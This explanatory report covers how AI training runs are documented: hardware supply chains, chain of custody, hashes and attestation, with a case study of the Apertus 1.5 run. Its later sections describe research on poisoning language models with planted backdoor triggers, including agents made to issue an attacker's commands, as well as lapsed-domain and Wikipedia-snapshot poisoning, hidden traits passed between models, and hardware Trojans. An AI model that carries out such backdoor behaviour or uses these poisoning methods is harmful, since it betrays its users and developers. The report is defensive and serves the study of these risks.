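# AI training runs: hardware supply chains, national control, and chain of custody for training data

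## What has to be accounted for in a training run?

A training run is the computation that turns data, code and starting weights into a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. The weights are numbers that determine how the model responds to an input, and a large language model has several billion of them. During the run, the computer repeatedly feeds data to the model, measures how wrong its predictions are and adjusts the weights slightly. The finished file contains only the adjusted weights, with no list of the documents or chips used to produce them.

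People outside the project, and often people inside it, therefore depend on records kept during the work. Most of their questions are about what hardware the developer used, what data went in, and who had the power to inspect, change or stop the work.

A customer that plans to build on a model wants to know that the file it received is the one the developer tested. A signed statement and a contract may be enough, since the customer can sue. In a copyright dispute, a court may face a narrower question, such as whether a particular book was in the training data, and the answer has to hold up against an opponent motivated to dispute it. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), left open whether to record only a dataset's address or to encode every item in it, so that someone could later check for a single example. A court would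 usually need the record of every item.

Regulators want documents they can compare across many developers. A government checking on a foreign developer may assume bad faith. It also cares about undeclared runs, and good records for one model are irrelevant to those. Developers ask their own suppliers the same questions, largely so they know which models to retrain when a dataset or software library turns out to be corrupt.

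For *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), the British innovation company Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, an Oxford research centre, surveyed and met people from industry and government. Of the 18 survey respondents, from 13 organisations, 78% said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and 28% said it had changed vendors over trust or compliance problems. These percentages are rough because the sample is so small.

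### One run, from chips to weights

Apertus 1.5 is a pair of language models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, from a Swiss group led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how the group built them, including its mistakes. Commercial developers disclose much less, so the gaps found here are probably wider for their models.

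The run needed several hundred servers built around Nvidia's GH200, a module that joins a general-purpose processor to a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI arithmetic. Each module passes from its designer to a chip factory, then to the firms that package it, build it into servers and ship it. Any of these firms could swap a part or alter the firmware, the low-level software stored in the device. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre list firmware backdoors and unverified chip supply among the hardware weaknesses. A reseller can also conceal where a chip has been.

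CSCS runs Alps, the supercomputer used for the training. The smaller model used 256 servers and the larger one 512. The project had a reservation on Alps, but for about two weeks another workload needed the whole machine, and training continued only in night and weekend slots. CSCS also upgraded the operating system and the GPU driver during the project. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that a driver update can change how a chip rounds its arithmetic and so alter the course of training. An inventory therefore needs to include driver versions as well as chip models.

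The data came from public datasets. Many image datasets contain web addresses rather than images, so the team downloaded the images itself. Until then, each website's owner held the image and could replace it. Internet service providers also turned out to have some power over the work. After repeated requests to blacklisted sites, they blocked an outgoing address that the whole supercomputing centre shared, and the team paused collection until it had a better filter.

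Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. For the first Apertus models, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (*Apertus*, 2025) also applied the opt-outs of January 2025 to older crawls. Xu and colleagues kept that rule, but they could apply it to images only where a dataset still included the address of the page where the image had appeared. Some datasets had kept only the address of an image host, and the missing page addresses could not be recovered at this stage.

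Next the team filtered the data and converted it to tokens, the short pieces of text, image or sound that the model handles as numbers. Every filter produces a new dataset, now held by the team and whoever administers its storage. A script meant to remove test questions deleted an entire dataset because of one flagged sample, but the team noticed before training. Automatic clean-up rules on the cluster erased part of the tokenised data, which the team regenerated from its preparation scripts.

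The team did not catch a third error before training began. The text collection was spread across personal directories with no single manifest, and the scripts that launched the smaller model's first run found only part of it, so the run went ahead without the English quality-web, mathematics and code subsets. The team later discarded the run, partly because of the missing data and partly because the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, was too high.

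The main training of Apertus 1.5 started from the finished weights of the first Apertus models, which had been trained on 15 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 GPUs. A full history of Apertus 1.5 has to include that earlier run as well as the further 4 trillion tokens for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one. The order of documents in training depends on the complete list of datasets, so the team froze the list for each stage before that stage began. Changing a list partway through a stage would have silently repeated some documents and skipped others.

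The longest stage of the larger model's run took 463 hours, in 65 separate segments. Between segments, the unfinished model sat in storage as a checkpoint, a saved copy of its weights. Someone with permission to write to that storage could have substituted another file, and the next segment would have loaded it. For this reason, Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend signing every checkpoint of a long job on shared machines. They add that checkpoints are huge and signing causes delay, so their signing library leaves the option off by default.

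Size also limits what a developer keeps. A full checkpoint of the 70-billion model takes about 1.2 terabytes, of which roughly 90% is optimiser state, the running totals that training needs to continue as before. Xu and colleagues kept that state only at the boundaries between phases, so an outsider can examine the checkpoints in between but cannot resume training from them exactly as it went. Other open projects keep more. *Olmo 3* (2025) includes all its intermediate checkpoints and the actual tokens used in its base training. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of experimental models trained on the Olmo 3 data mix, includes 386 full training states and the order of the data, so anyone can regenerate the data used at any step.

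After further rounds of tuning, the team published the weights on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. The published file differs from the one that training produced because the team removed the rows that would have let the model generate images and sound. This edit doesn't change the text output, but a verifier who compared the two files without a record of it would still see a mismatch and couldn't tell whether the edit was innocent or hostile. Users then make their own compressed versions. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that these often keep the original's name although they behave differently.

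### The terms, with an example of each

Provenance is where something came from and what people have done to it since. For a set of court judgments, it might include the address and date of the download and the script used to remove personal names. Machine-learning engineers often call this lineage. Chaudhuri and colleagues use "lineage" only for the sequence of transformations, and "provenance" for a broader record that also covers the systems involved and the signatures on inputs and outputs.

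A chain of custody is stricter than a statement of origin because it is an unbroken record of who held an item, when, and what they did to it. Suppose a publisher sends a disk of scanned books to a developer by courier, and each party signs at the handover. If one week is missing from the record, the stated origin may still be correct, but nobody can rule out that the disk was swapped then.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. SHA-256, the function Google uses in its catalogue of models and datasets, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. It also turns a terabyte of weights into 64 characters. Two people can check whether they hold the same file by comparing hashes over the telephone, but the hash doesn't show who made the file.

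A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a secret key. The signer uses the key to compute a value from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that value. A customer who downloads weights from a mirror site can then confirm that the developer signed exactly those weights. How much a signature proves depends on who holds the key. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype that produces a signed inventory for each training job, signs them all with a single key pair managed by the platform. Anyone who relies on these inventories must trust the platform's operator, and a thief with the secret key could sign false inventories that pass the signature check.

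An attestation is a signed statement about an item or a machine. For example, a training platform might sign a statement that a job read a dataset with one hash and wrote a checkpoint with another. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a measurement of the software it is running, sometimes from inside a trusted execution environment, which is a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read.

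Checking of this kind has to stop somewhere, and that point is called the root of trust. If a manufacturer places a secret key in each chip at the factory, a verifier can trace the chip's signed statements back to that key but no further. A signature made with the key can't show whether the manufacturer kept a copy of it.

Something is tamper-evident if changes to it can be detected afterwards. Anyone can cut a numbered seal on a crate, for example, but the cut shows. Something tamper-proof could not be changed at all. The two terms are often confused, and Chaudhuri and colleagues apply both to signed provenance. Hashes and signatures only make changes detectable, and somebody still has to check the data against something the intruder could not reach. A person who can replace both a file and the only copy of its hash can change the file without being detected. Public append-only logs exist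 largely to deal with that problem.

### Four claims about a record

A developer that says it has records of its training run may be making any of four claims, and people can easily mistake evidence for one claim as evidence for the others.

The weakest is that the record exists. Even this can fail for good, because nobody can rebuild a training history afterwards in the way that a programmer can recompile a program. Small variations in timing and rounding mean that two runs of the same procedure give different weights, and Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that the record made at the time is the only authoritative account. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list what such a record should tie to the finished file:

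- the versions of the datasets and the rules for sampling from them
- the training code and its configuration
- the software environment
- settings such as the learning rate and the random seeds
- the type of chip and its drivers
- start and end times, with hashes of the logs and outputs

They also design their checks on the assumption that signed records will often be missing or unreliable.

A second claim is that the record is unaltered. Hashes and signatures support this claim well, as long as the keys are secure and a reference copy is kept where someone tampering with the record can't change it.

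A record that nobody has altered may still have been false when it was written. *Attestream* (2026), a proposed system for distributing data to model builders, makes each recipient register the hash of any model derived from the data. The system can confirm that a recipient registered a hash, but not that the hash belongs to a real model trained on that data. A recipient could register the hash of a random file instead. If the training platform attests to the record, the problem shifts to whether the platform itself is secure. In an example from Cesarano and Monperrus, an intruder who controls the training cluster produces a sabotaged model with valid paperwork. Records can also be wrong when nobody intends to deceive. Near the end of the larger Apertus run, some of the smaller datasets ran out and the mixture drifted from its target, so a signed copy of the planned mixture would not have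 matched the data actually used.

The last claim, that the record is complete, is the hardest to support, because any evidence against it lies outside the record. A list of datasets can be signed, unaltered and accurate on every line and still omit a dataset. What counts as complete also depends on who is using the record. Xu and colleagues log about 2 million GPU-hours for the main training stages, but the project had an allocation of 9 million, which also had to cover later tuning, evaluation and trial runs. A customer who cares only about the released weights can ignore much of the difference, while a government looking for undeclared training would examine it first.

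A developer cannot fill every gap in its records. The released Apertus models sometimes claim that another company made them, although the team found no such statement in its tuning data. The team suspects the cause is text generated by other models, whose training history it does not have. A developer can still record what it does not know. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes an inventory tool that labels each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved. The Apertus team did something similar by hand when it noted the image datasets for which it had no way to apply opt-outs.

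## What can go wrong when the history of training data is unknown?

Text of unknown history may include passages that an attacker planted. A web page may have changed since somebody checked it, a book may have come from a pirate site, and another model may have generated text that looks human-written. A custody record would prevent some of these problems but would only help people trace the damage from others.

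### Planted text

Poisoning means adding examples to training data to change how the finished model behaves. Attackers often aim for a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, because the model then looks normal in ordinary tests. Researchers used to measure the threat by the share of the data an attacker controlled. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an earlier study in which poison made up 0.1% of the training data, and three of the four planted behaviours survived later tuning. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, 0.1% is billions of tokens, more than most attackers could supply.

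Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, including repeats, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. At every size, 250 documents were enough but 100 were not. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

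The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on whether the model learned the backdoor. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted early survives the tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant.

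Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that issues computer commands. When the trigger was a kind of text that occurs naturally in users' requests, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string, it did so on 10.5%. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

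In a single training run with 2,500 documents, ten times the number that Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts. Their figure of 250 is therefore a poor guide to what other behaviours require. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, also found that the count of poisoned examples mattered and the share did not, but none of its 161 runs produced a working backdoor with fewer than 750. The share does matter for general quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that a model's loss of quality on clean text grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share.

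An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often this would work through comments on public web pages, using simulated comments to avoid harming real sites. Of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most large text datasets, about 3.4% had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters of an open dataset. Together, these rates mean that planted comments could reach the training data through about 0.13% of crawled documents, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the same dataset. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

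Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on planted comments that favoured one company over another. The comments shifted the models' preferences, but later tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. Hu and colleagues found instead that larger models kept more of the backdoor. A mild preference and a triggered command are very different behaviours, so neither trend is strong evidence about commercial models many times larger.

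A custody record would not have stopped a planted comment, because the site did serve the page, the crawler did download it, and every hash would match. Once somebody finds a poisoned document, the developer can use the record to look for others from the same source and work out which checkpoints had already been trained on them. The record can prevent poisoning only if the attacker acts after collection, for example by adding files to a dataset in storage. Comparing the dataset with the earlier hashes would then expose the addition before training began.

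### Pages that change after the check

Many image datasets list only captioned web addresses, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage publishers from distributing the images themselves. When a site's owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can buy it and serve a different image at the old address, which the dataset still pairs with the old caption. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that, for less than 60 dollars a year, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset they priced. In LAION-400M, which has about 400 million images, that is about 40,000 images.

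Poisoning far fewer images can be enough. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They also bought several lapsed domains from each dataset, served no images from them and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already poisoned the datasets this way and found none.

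Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with a SHA-256 hash for each image, and the most popular download tool now has an option to check them. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper came without hashes. Some image collections, including the one for Apertus 1.5, are still distributed as addresses.

Checking hashes can discard many usable images. Carlini and colleagues had the original files for a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for harmless reasons such as resizing, yet a strict check would discard them all. Looser fingerprints that tolerate resizing would keep more images, but an attacker can alter an image so that it still passes the check.

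A custody record prevents this harm more directly than any other described here, provided that it holds a hash of each item from the time of the check and the downloader rejects whatever doesn't match. A hash made later protects the item only against changes after that point. Collecting COYO-700M, another image dataset, took nearly a year, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already hosted on lapsed domains that anyone could buy for less than 1,000 dollars in total.

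Wikipedia's periodic snapshots have a related weakness that hashes would not fix. Because the schedule is predictable, a vandal can edit an article just before the snapshot copies it. Editors may remove the change within minutes, but it stays in the snapshot, and everyone downloads the same bad file with the same valid hash. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English articles this way, ignoring obstacles such as account bans. Wikipedia's edit history would let someone trace the changes later but would not keep them out of the snapshot. To do that, Carlini and colleagues recommended delaying each snapshot's release and applying moderators' corrections first.

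### Copies from unlawful sources

In July 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement between authors and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to the Associated Press report *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them.

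An earlier judge in the case, William Alsup, ruled in 2025 that training on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books through pirate websites. The company's legal exposure therefore came from how it obtained the copies. A bought file and a pirated file of the same book can be identical byte for byte, in which case they would have the same hash and the same effect on the weights. Telling them apart would require a record of the acquisition, such as a receipt or a licence, because examining the data or the model would show no difference.

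The settlement leaves wider legal questions unresolved. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that it is the largest known settlement in a US copyright case and that the lawsuit is one of dozens brought by copyright owners. Another court could decide that the training itself infringes copyright, in which case proof of buying the book might not be a defence.

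An enforced rule that no file enters the training set without a recorded lawful source might have prevented the downloads, but a custody record alone would not have. The record is more useful to a developer that buys a dataset, because the seller may know about a pirated source when the buyer doesn't. It also helps afterwards, because paying for each book requires a list of the books. A developer that knowingly uses a pirate site has a reason not to keep such a list, although documentation laws limit that choice.

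### Traits inherited from other models

Developers often train one model on text that another has generated. This can give the second model a preference that the text never mentions, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported and named subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and ask it to continue short sequences of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format, then train a "student", which starts from the same weights as the teacher, on the remaining sequences. The student becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

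The effect extends beyond animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on a teacher's filtered answers became better at counting letters, reaching 59.8% accuracy, 32.5 points above the model it started from. But the effect is unreliable. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) got a clear result from the basic method in only one of four models, and the method failed for more complex ideas such as "AI is superior to humans".

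Researchers disagree about which models can pass traits to each other. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences between an OLMo and a Qwen model, which come from unrelated families, and found no transfer in either direction. *Beyond Owls* also found none when the student and teacher came from different families. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), which used models without assistant tuning, found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and architecture. A developer who avoids text from close relatives of its own model probably lowers the risk, but can't be sure of eliminating it.

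Reading training data is a weak defence against unwanted traits passed on by the model that wrote it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrased ordinary text, and strict filters removed any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. A student model trained on the remaining paraphrases still showed a stronger preference for dolphins, which rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it.

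Even training a model on a dataset and testing the result can miss behavior that the dataset will cause when mixed with other data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A student model trained on those lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the teacher model had written for other users without the German instruction. A new student trained on all the lists answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

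Their explanation is that the first dataset leaves the cause of the German ambiguous. The number task and the name always appear together, and training tends to link the trait to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. The added lists contain the task without the trait, so the link shifts to the name. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that reaches the student is

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

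where P is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, the 5,000 poisoned lists give 3% on their own and 76% after the addition. The experiments used small models and mostly fine-tuning, so the effect may not carry over to a full training run. Still, a supplier's clean test result for one dataset may not hold once a developer mixes it with others.

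A model can also pass on a trait without supplying any text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model that only scored a student's answers passed its preference to the student in 18 of 48 settings, though the effect was small. An inventory of training texts would omit that judge. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed chains in which each student taught the next. When a trait reached the first student, it faded slowly over later generations, so a record that names only the immediate teacher may omit the model the trait came from.

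A custody record lets a developer find the model that wrote or scored the data and test it directly, though the record doesn't itself remove a trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests that this may still work where filtering fails, but did not test the idea. The developer could then prevent the trait by leaving the data out, or at least know where to look when odd behaviour appears. Text from unknown models that people have posted on the web usually has no such record.

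## How can a buyer find out where AI hardware came from and whether it was altered?

Chips, like training data, pass through many hands before a developer uses them, and the developer usually deals only with the last seller. A buyer can compare a delivered server with a parts list that the manufacturer signed at the factory, which should reveal many of the parts swapped after that. The buyer is much less likely to find out what happened before the manufacturer signed the list, especially inside the chips.

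### From design to delivery

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, is based in California and owns no chip factories. Its main training chips are made by TSMC in Taiwan, a foundry, which is a firm that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC prints the circuits with machines from the Dutch company ASML. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron make the fast memory that sits beside the processor. A packaging plant, often in Taiwan, joins the processor and memory on a shared base. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta, Taiwanese firms with plants in several countries, mount the packages on circuit boards and build the servers. Firmware comes from several of these companies, because the GPU, network card, drives and main board each have their own.

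The *Business* section of Nvidia's annual report for fiscal year 2026 lists server makers, system integrators and distributors among the company's direct customers. A developer may therefore own thousands of Nvidia chips without buying anything directly from Nvidia.

Most of this work happens in Asia. According to the trade-credit insurer Atradius, Asian economies account for 65% of measured exports of AI-enabling goods, with China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Singapore and South Korea among the largest exporters. But export figures are a poor guide to where a particular part was made, because Hong Kong and Singapore also re-export goods from elsewhere.

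Firms often produce outside the country where they have their headquarters. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, such as helium, chip design and data-centre capacity. Companies based in Switzerland supply nine of the elements, but only one of those nine is produced or operated on Swiss territory. Vietnam hosts four elements, including the assembly and testing of chips, but its own firms supply only one. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a company's headquarters nor its production in a country proves that the government has control. About a third of the elements appear in none of the 117 policy documents they examined. Governments tend to name finished products and overlook materials, packaging and networking hardware.

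### What a buyer can compare

A hardware bill of materials is a structured list of the parts in a product and the firms that made them. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes trials of several manufacturers' checks on laptops and servers. Intel's scheme stores a file for each machine with its components' part, batch, serial and lot numbers and information about their origin. A buyer can search this file for a recalled batch or a banned supplier. However, unless a list is signed and linked in some way to the physical machine, the buyer has to trust the seller that it is accurate.

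A platform certificate gives a buyer the manufacturer's signed list of components and the identity of a security chip on the main board, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The chip's maker gives each TPM its own key, so a certificate copied from a genuine server would not match the TPM in a fake one. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2026) sets the current format, which also allows roots of trust other than a TPM.

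Device identity keys work by challenge and response. The buyer's software sends the device a new value, the device signs it with a private key, and the software checks the signature against the maker's certificate. A recorded answer would fail because the value changes each time. One of the servers in the NIST tests, an HPE ProLiant DL360, had an identity key that could not be exported from its TPM. The Seagate hard drives had their own keys, so the software could check each drive separately from its server.

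Firmware needs different checks, because an attacker can change it without touching a part. With signed firmware, a device refuses to load code that lacks the maker's signature. An old version with a known flaw may still have a valid signature, so the buyer also needs to know which version is running. Measured boot records this. Before each program starts, the one before it computes the new program's hash and sends it to the TPM, which updates a running value:

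new value = hash(old value followed by the new program's hash)

Software can add to this value but cannot reset it without restarting the machine. The buyer compares the result with a reference value from the manufacturer. Reference values can be hard to get. Seagate gave the NIST team the correct values for its drives directly, but Diamond and colleagues would have preferred a published list.

A training server contains many devices with their own firmware, and the main processor's startup record may cover few of them. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs, sets out five steps for a server to check its components. The server identifies which devices are present, collects measurements of their firmware, checks their certificates, checks their signatures on the measurements, and then either accepts each device or decides how to handle it. The Security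 Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) standard defines messages for this exchange, so a server can check a GPU from one company and a network card from another in the same way. The devices' responses can also be sent to someone outside the data centre, which is the basis of remote attestation.

All these answers depend on the root of trust inside each device, and most manufacturers keep its design secret. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra, an open alternative. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) describes it as a block that manufacturers can build into processors, GPUs and drives, with a public specification and open hardware design and firmware. Outsiders can check the design for mistakes, but they can't easily confirm that a particular chip contains it unaltered. In *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks*, written before 2026, ABI Research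 noted that no vendor had yet announced a specific product line with Caliptra, though it expected adoption to speed up in 2026. A supplier's membership of the project doesn't show that a particular model includes Caliptra, so a buyer would need to ask about the exact model.

Seals and transport records help a buyer check whether anyone tampered with the hardware in transit. The shipper notes the number on each seal, every carrier signs at the handover, and the recipient compares the numbers on arrival. HP's laptops in the NIST tests had an electronic equivalent, a sensor that locked the machine when someone removed the cover. If a seal is hard to copy, finding it intact is good evidence that nobody opened the crate, but it doesn't show that the seller packed genuine parts.

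### One server, checked on delivery

Suppose a university orders a Dell PowerEdge R650, one of the servers in the NIST tests, directly from Dell. After assembly, the factory collects the identifiers of the server's parts. iDRAC, a small built-in computer that administrators use to manage the server remotely, creates a pair of cryptographic keys and protects the private one in hardware. Dell then signs a certificate containing the parts list and the public key, stores it in iDRAC and validates it before shipping the server.

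When the server arrives, an administrator connects it to an isolated network and starts it from a clean copy of Windows supplied over that network. The administrator then runs Dell's checking program, which needs no internet connection.

1. The program reads the certificate from iDRAC and checks that its signature leads back to Dell's root certificate.
2. It challenges iDRAC to prove that it holds the matching private key. If this or the first check fails, the program reports a failure and ignores the parts list.
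3. It collects the identifiers of the parts now in the server, including the TPM.
4. It compares them with the certificate and reports "Match" or "Mismatch".

If someone had replaced a hard drive in transit, the program would report a mismatch and show both the expected drive and the one it found. A legitimate repair would also cause a mismatch. In its guide to the program, Dell (2020) excluded replaced parts and sales through resellers. By the time of the NIST tests, Dell's technicians could create a new list after a repair and send it to Dell for signing. Some of the laptops instead used "delta" certificates, in which the owner signs for each authorised change. Together with the factory certificate, these form a chain of custody for the machine's parts.

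The R650 is a general-purpose server, and the check may cover less of a machine built for training. Dell's 2020 list of supported components included processors, memory, drives and network cards but did not name GPUs. It also excluded InfiniBand, a type of network link that many training clusters use. A later Dell guide adds cards in the server's expansion slots, which would include some GPUs. Large training servers often have their GPUs on a separate board, so a buyer should ask whether the certificate lists each GPU by serial number.

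Diamond and colleagues tested whether such checks catch a swap, though on other machines. They gave Intel's software the parts file of a different computer, then the wrong certificate, and it rejected both. Another tool detected changes they made to the simulated hardware of a virtual machine. But they state that this was not a red-team exercise, in which testers try to defeat the defences. A counterfeit part that reports the genuine part's serial number might pass if it has no key of its own to check. An extra chip that sends no identifying information might not appear in the comparison.

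### Changes inside a chip

A server that matches its certificate could still contain a chip that differs from its design. Someone who alters the chip's layout files, either before they reach the foundry or once they are there, can add a hidden function known as a hardware Trojan. Software updates cannot remove it from the finished chip.

Endres Puschner, Thorben Moos and colleagues tested whether inspectors could find such changes with an electron microscope. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Moos had earlier designed four chips and had them made with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. The team could not alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the design files instead, which created the same kind of mismatch between chip and design. The others then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were. They took several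 thousand images of the chips' lowest layers and compared more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that designers combine into a chip.

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, with about 500 false alarms. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a single speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. They suggested that cleaner rooms and better microscopes would help.

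In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used the same images to ask whether better pictures would be enough. They located the vias, tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots, in up to 50 examples of each type of cell and kept the dots that most examples shared. This removed much of the noise from individual pictures. They then compared cells of the same width but different function, scoring each pair by the share of vias that lined up. For example, two OR gates with 12 of 16 vias matching score 0.75.

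Most pairs of cells were easy to tell apart. But the 28-nanometre chip had five pairs with a perfect similarity score of 1, the 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one each, and the 65-nanometre chip had none. Many of the most similar pairs have opposite functions. For example, one cell passes a signal on unchanged while the other reverses it. Sharper pictures of the same features may not distinguish such cells, but more expensive methods that reveal the chemical treatment of the silicon might.

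To show how an attacker could exploit this, Dorschel and colleagues altered the layout of Ibex, an open-source processor core. Swapping two cells in a 28-nanometre version, or three in a 65-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. Any program could then read the secret keys the processor is supposed to protect. They concluded from microscope images of nearly all the cells involved that the inspection would miss the swaps, but they did not manufacture the altered chips.

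Their new method also caught all 40 changes in the original challenge. The detection rate therefore depends heavily on who chooses the changes. The original figure of 37 in 40 is encouraging for arbitrary swaps, but an attacker who knows the cell library would swap cells that look alike. Chip designers can counter this by leaving those cells out of sensitive designs, which Dorschel and colleagues expect to have little effect on chip area or speed.

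This kind of inspection is of little use to an ordinary buyer. It destroys the chip, so the buyer can at best use the result to guess about the rest of the batch. It also requires the layout files, which companies such as Nvidia do not give to customers. Current AI chips have much finer features than the ones in these studies. X-ray methods can leave the chip intact, but the highest-resolution ones need a particle accelerator.

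Buyers today cannot confirm that the particular accelerators in their racks match the original designs. They also have to trust that the manufacturer kept its signing keys safe and that the parts list was correct when the factory signed it.

### Accusations of hidden functions

Public accusations are hard to settle for the same reasons. In 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Big Hack* reported that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips to server boards from Supermicro, an American company. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the story. Supermicro later said that an outside firm had examined a sample of its boards and found no malicious hardware, but Bloomberg stood by its report. The firm's findings are evidence against a widespread attack, but they don't rule out tampering with boards it didn't examine.

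In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited remarks by American experts about tracking and remote shutdown but published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied having any backdoors, and its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* argued that such features would help hackers. The accusation is weak without a technical finding, but Chinese customers had no practical way to verify Nvidia's denial.

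### Smuggled and resold chips

A chip can be genuine and unaltered and still have been smuggled. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so smugglers buy them elsewhere and send them there. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because the total has to be inferred from reported cases and other indirect evidence.

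The factory checks do little to detect smuggling. A smuggled server with all its original parts would still match its certificate, because the certificate records what left the factory, not who owned the machine afterwards. Labels offer even less protection because they can be replaced. In a case the US Department of Justice announced in December 2025, prosecutors described workers replacing Nvidia's labels on GPUs with those of an invented company. Relabelling doesn't change a key inside the chip, but to detect a diversion, someone must read the key and have a record of the intended owner.

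A buyer of second-hand hardware can ask for the invoice from every earlier sale and check the serial numbers with the manufacturer. A missing invoice breaks the chain of custody but doesn't prove smuggling. Finding out where a chip is now requires separate location checks.

### Rules that exclude suppliers

Because inspection can establish so little, some governments exclude suppliers instead of judging individual devices. US law bars federal agencies from buying certain equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A further ban, due to take effect in December 2027, covers products and services that contain chips from three Chinese manufacturers, including SMIC.

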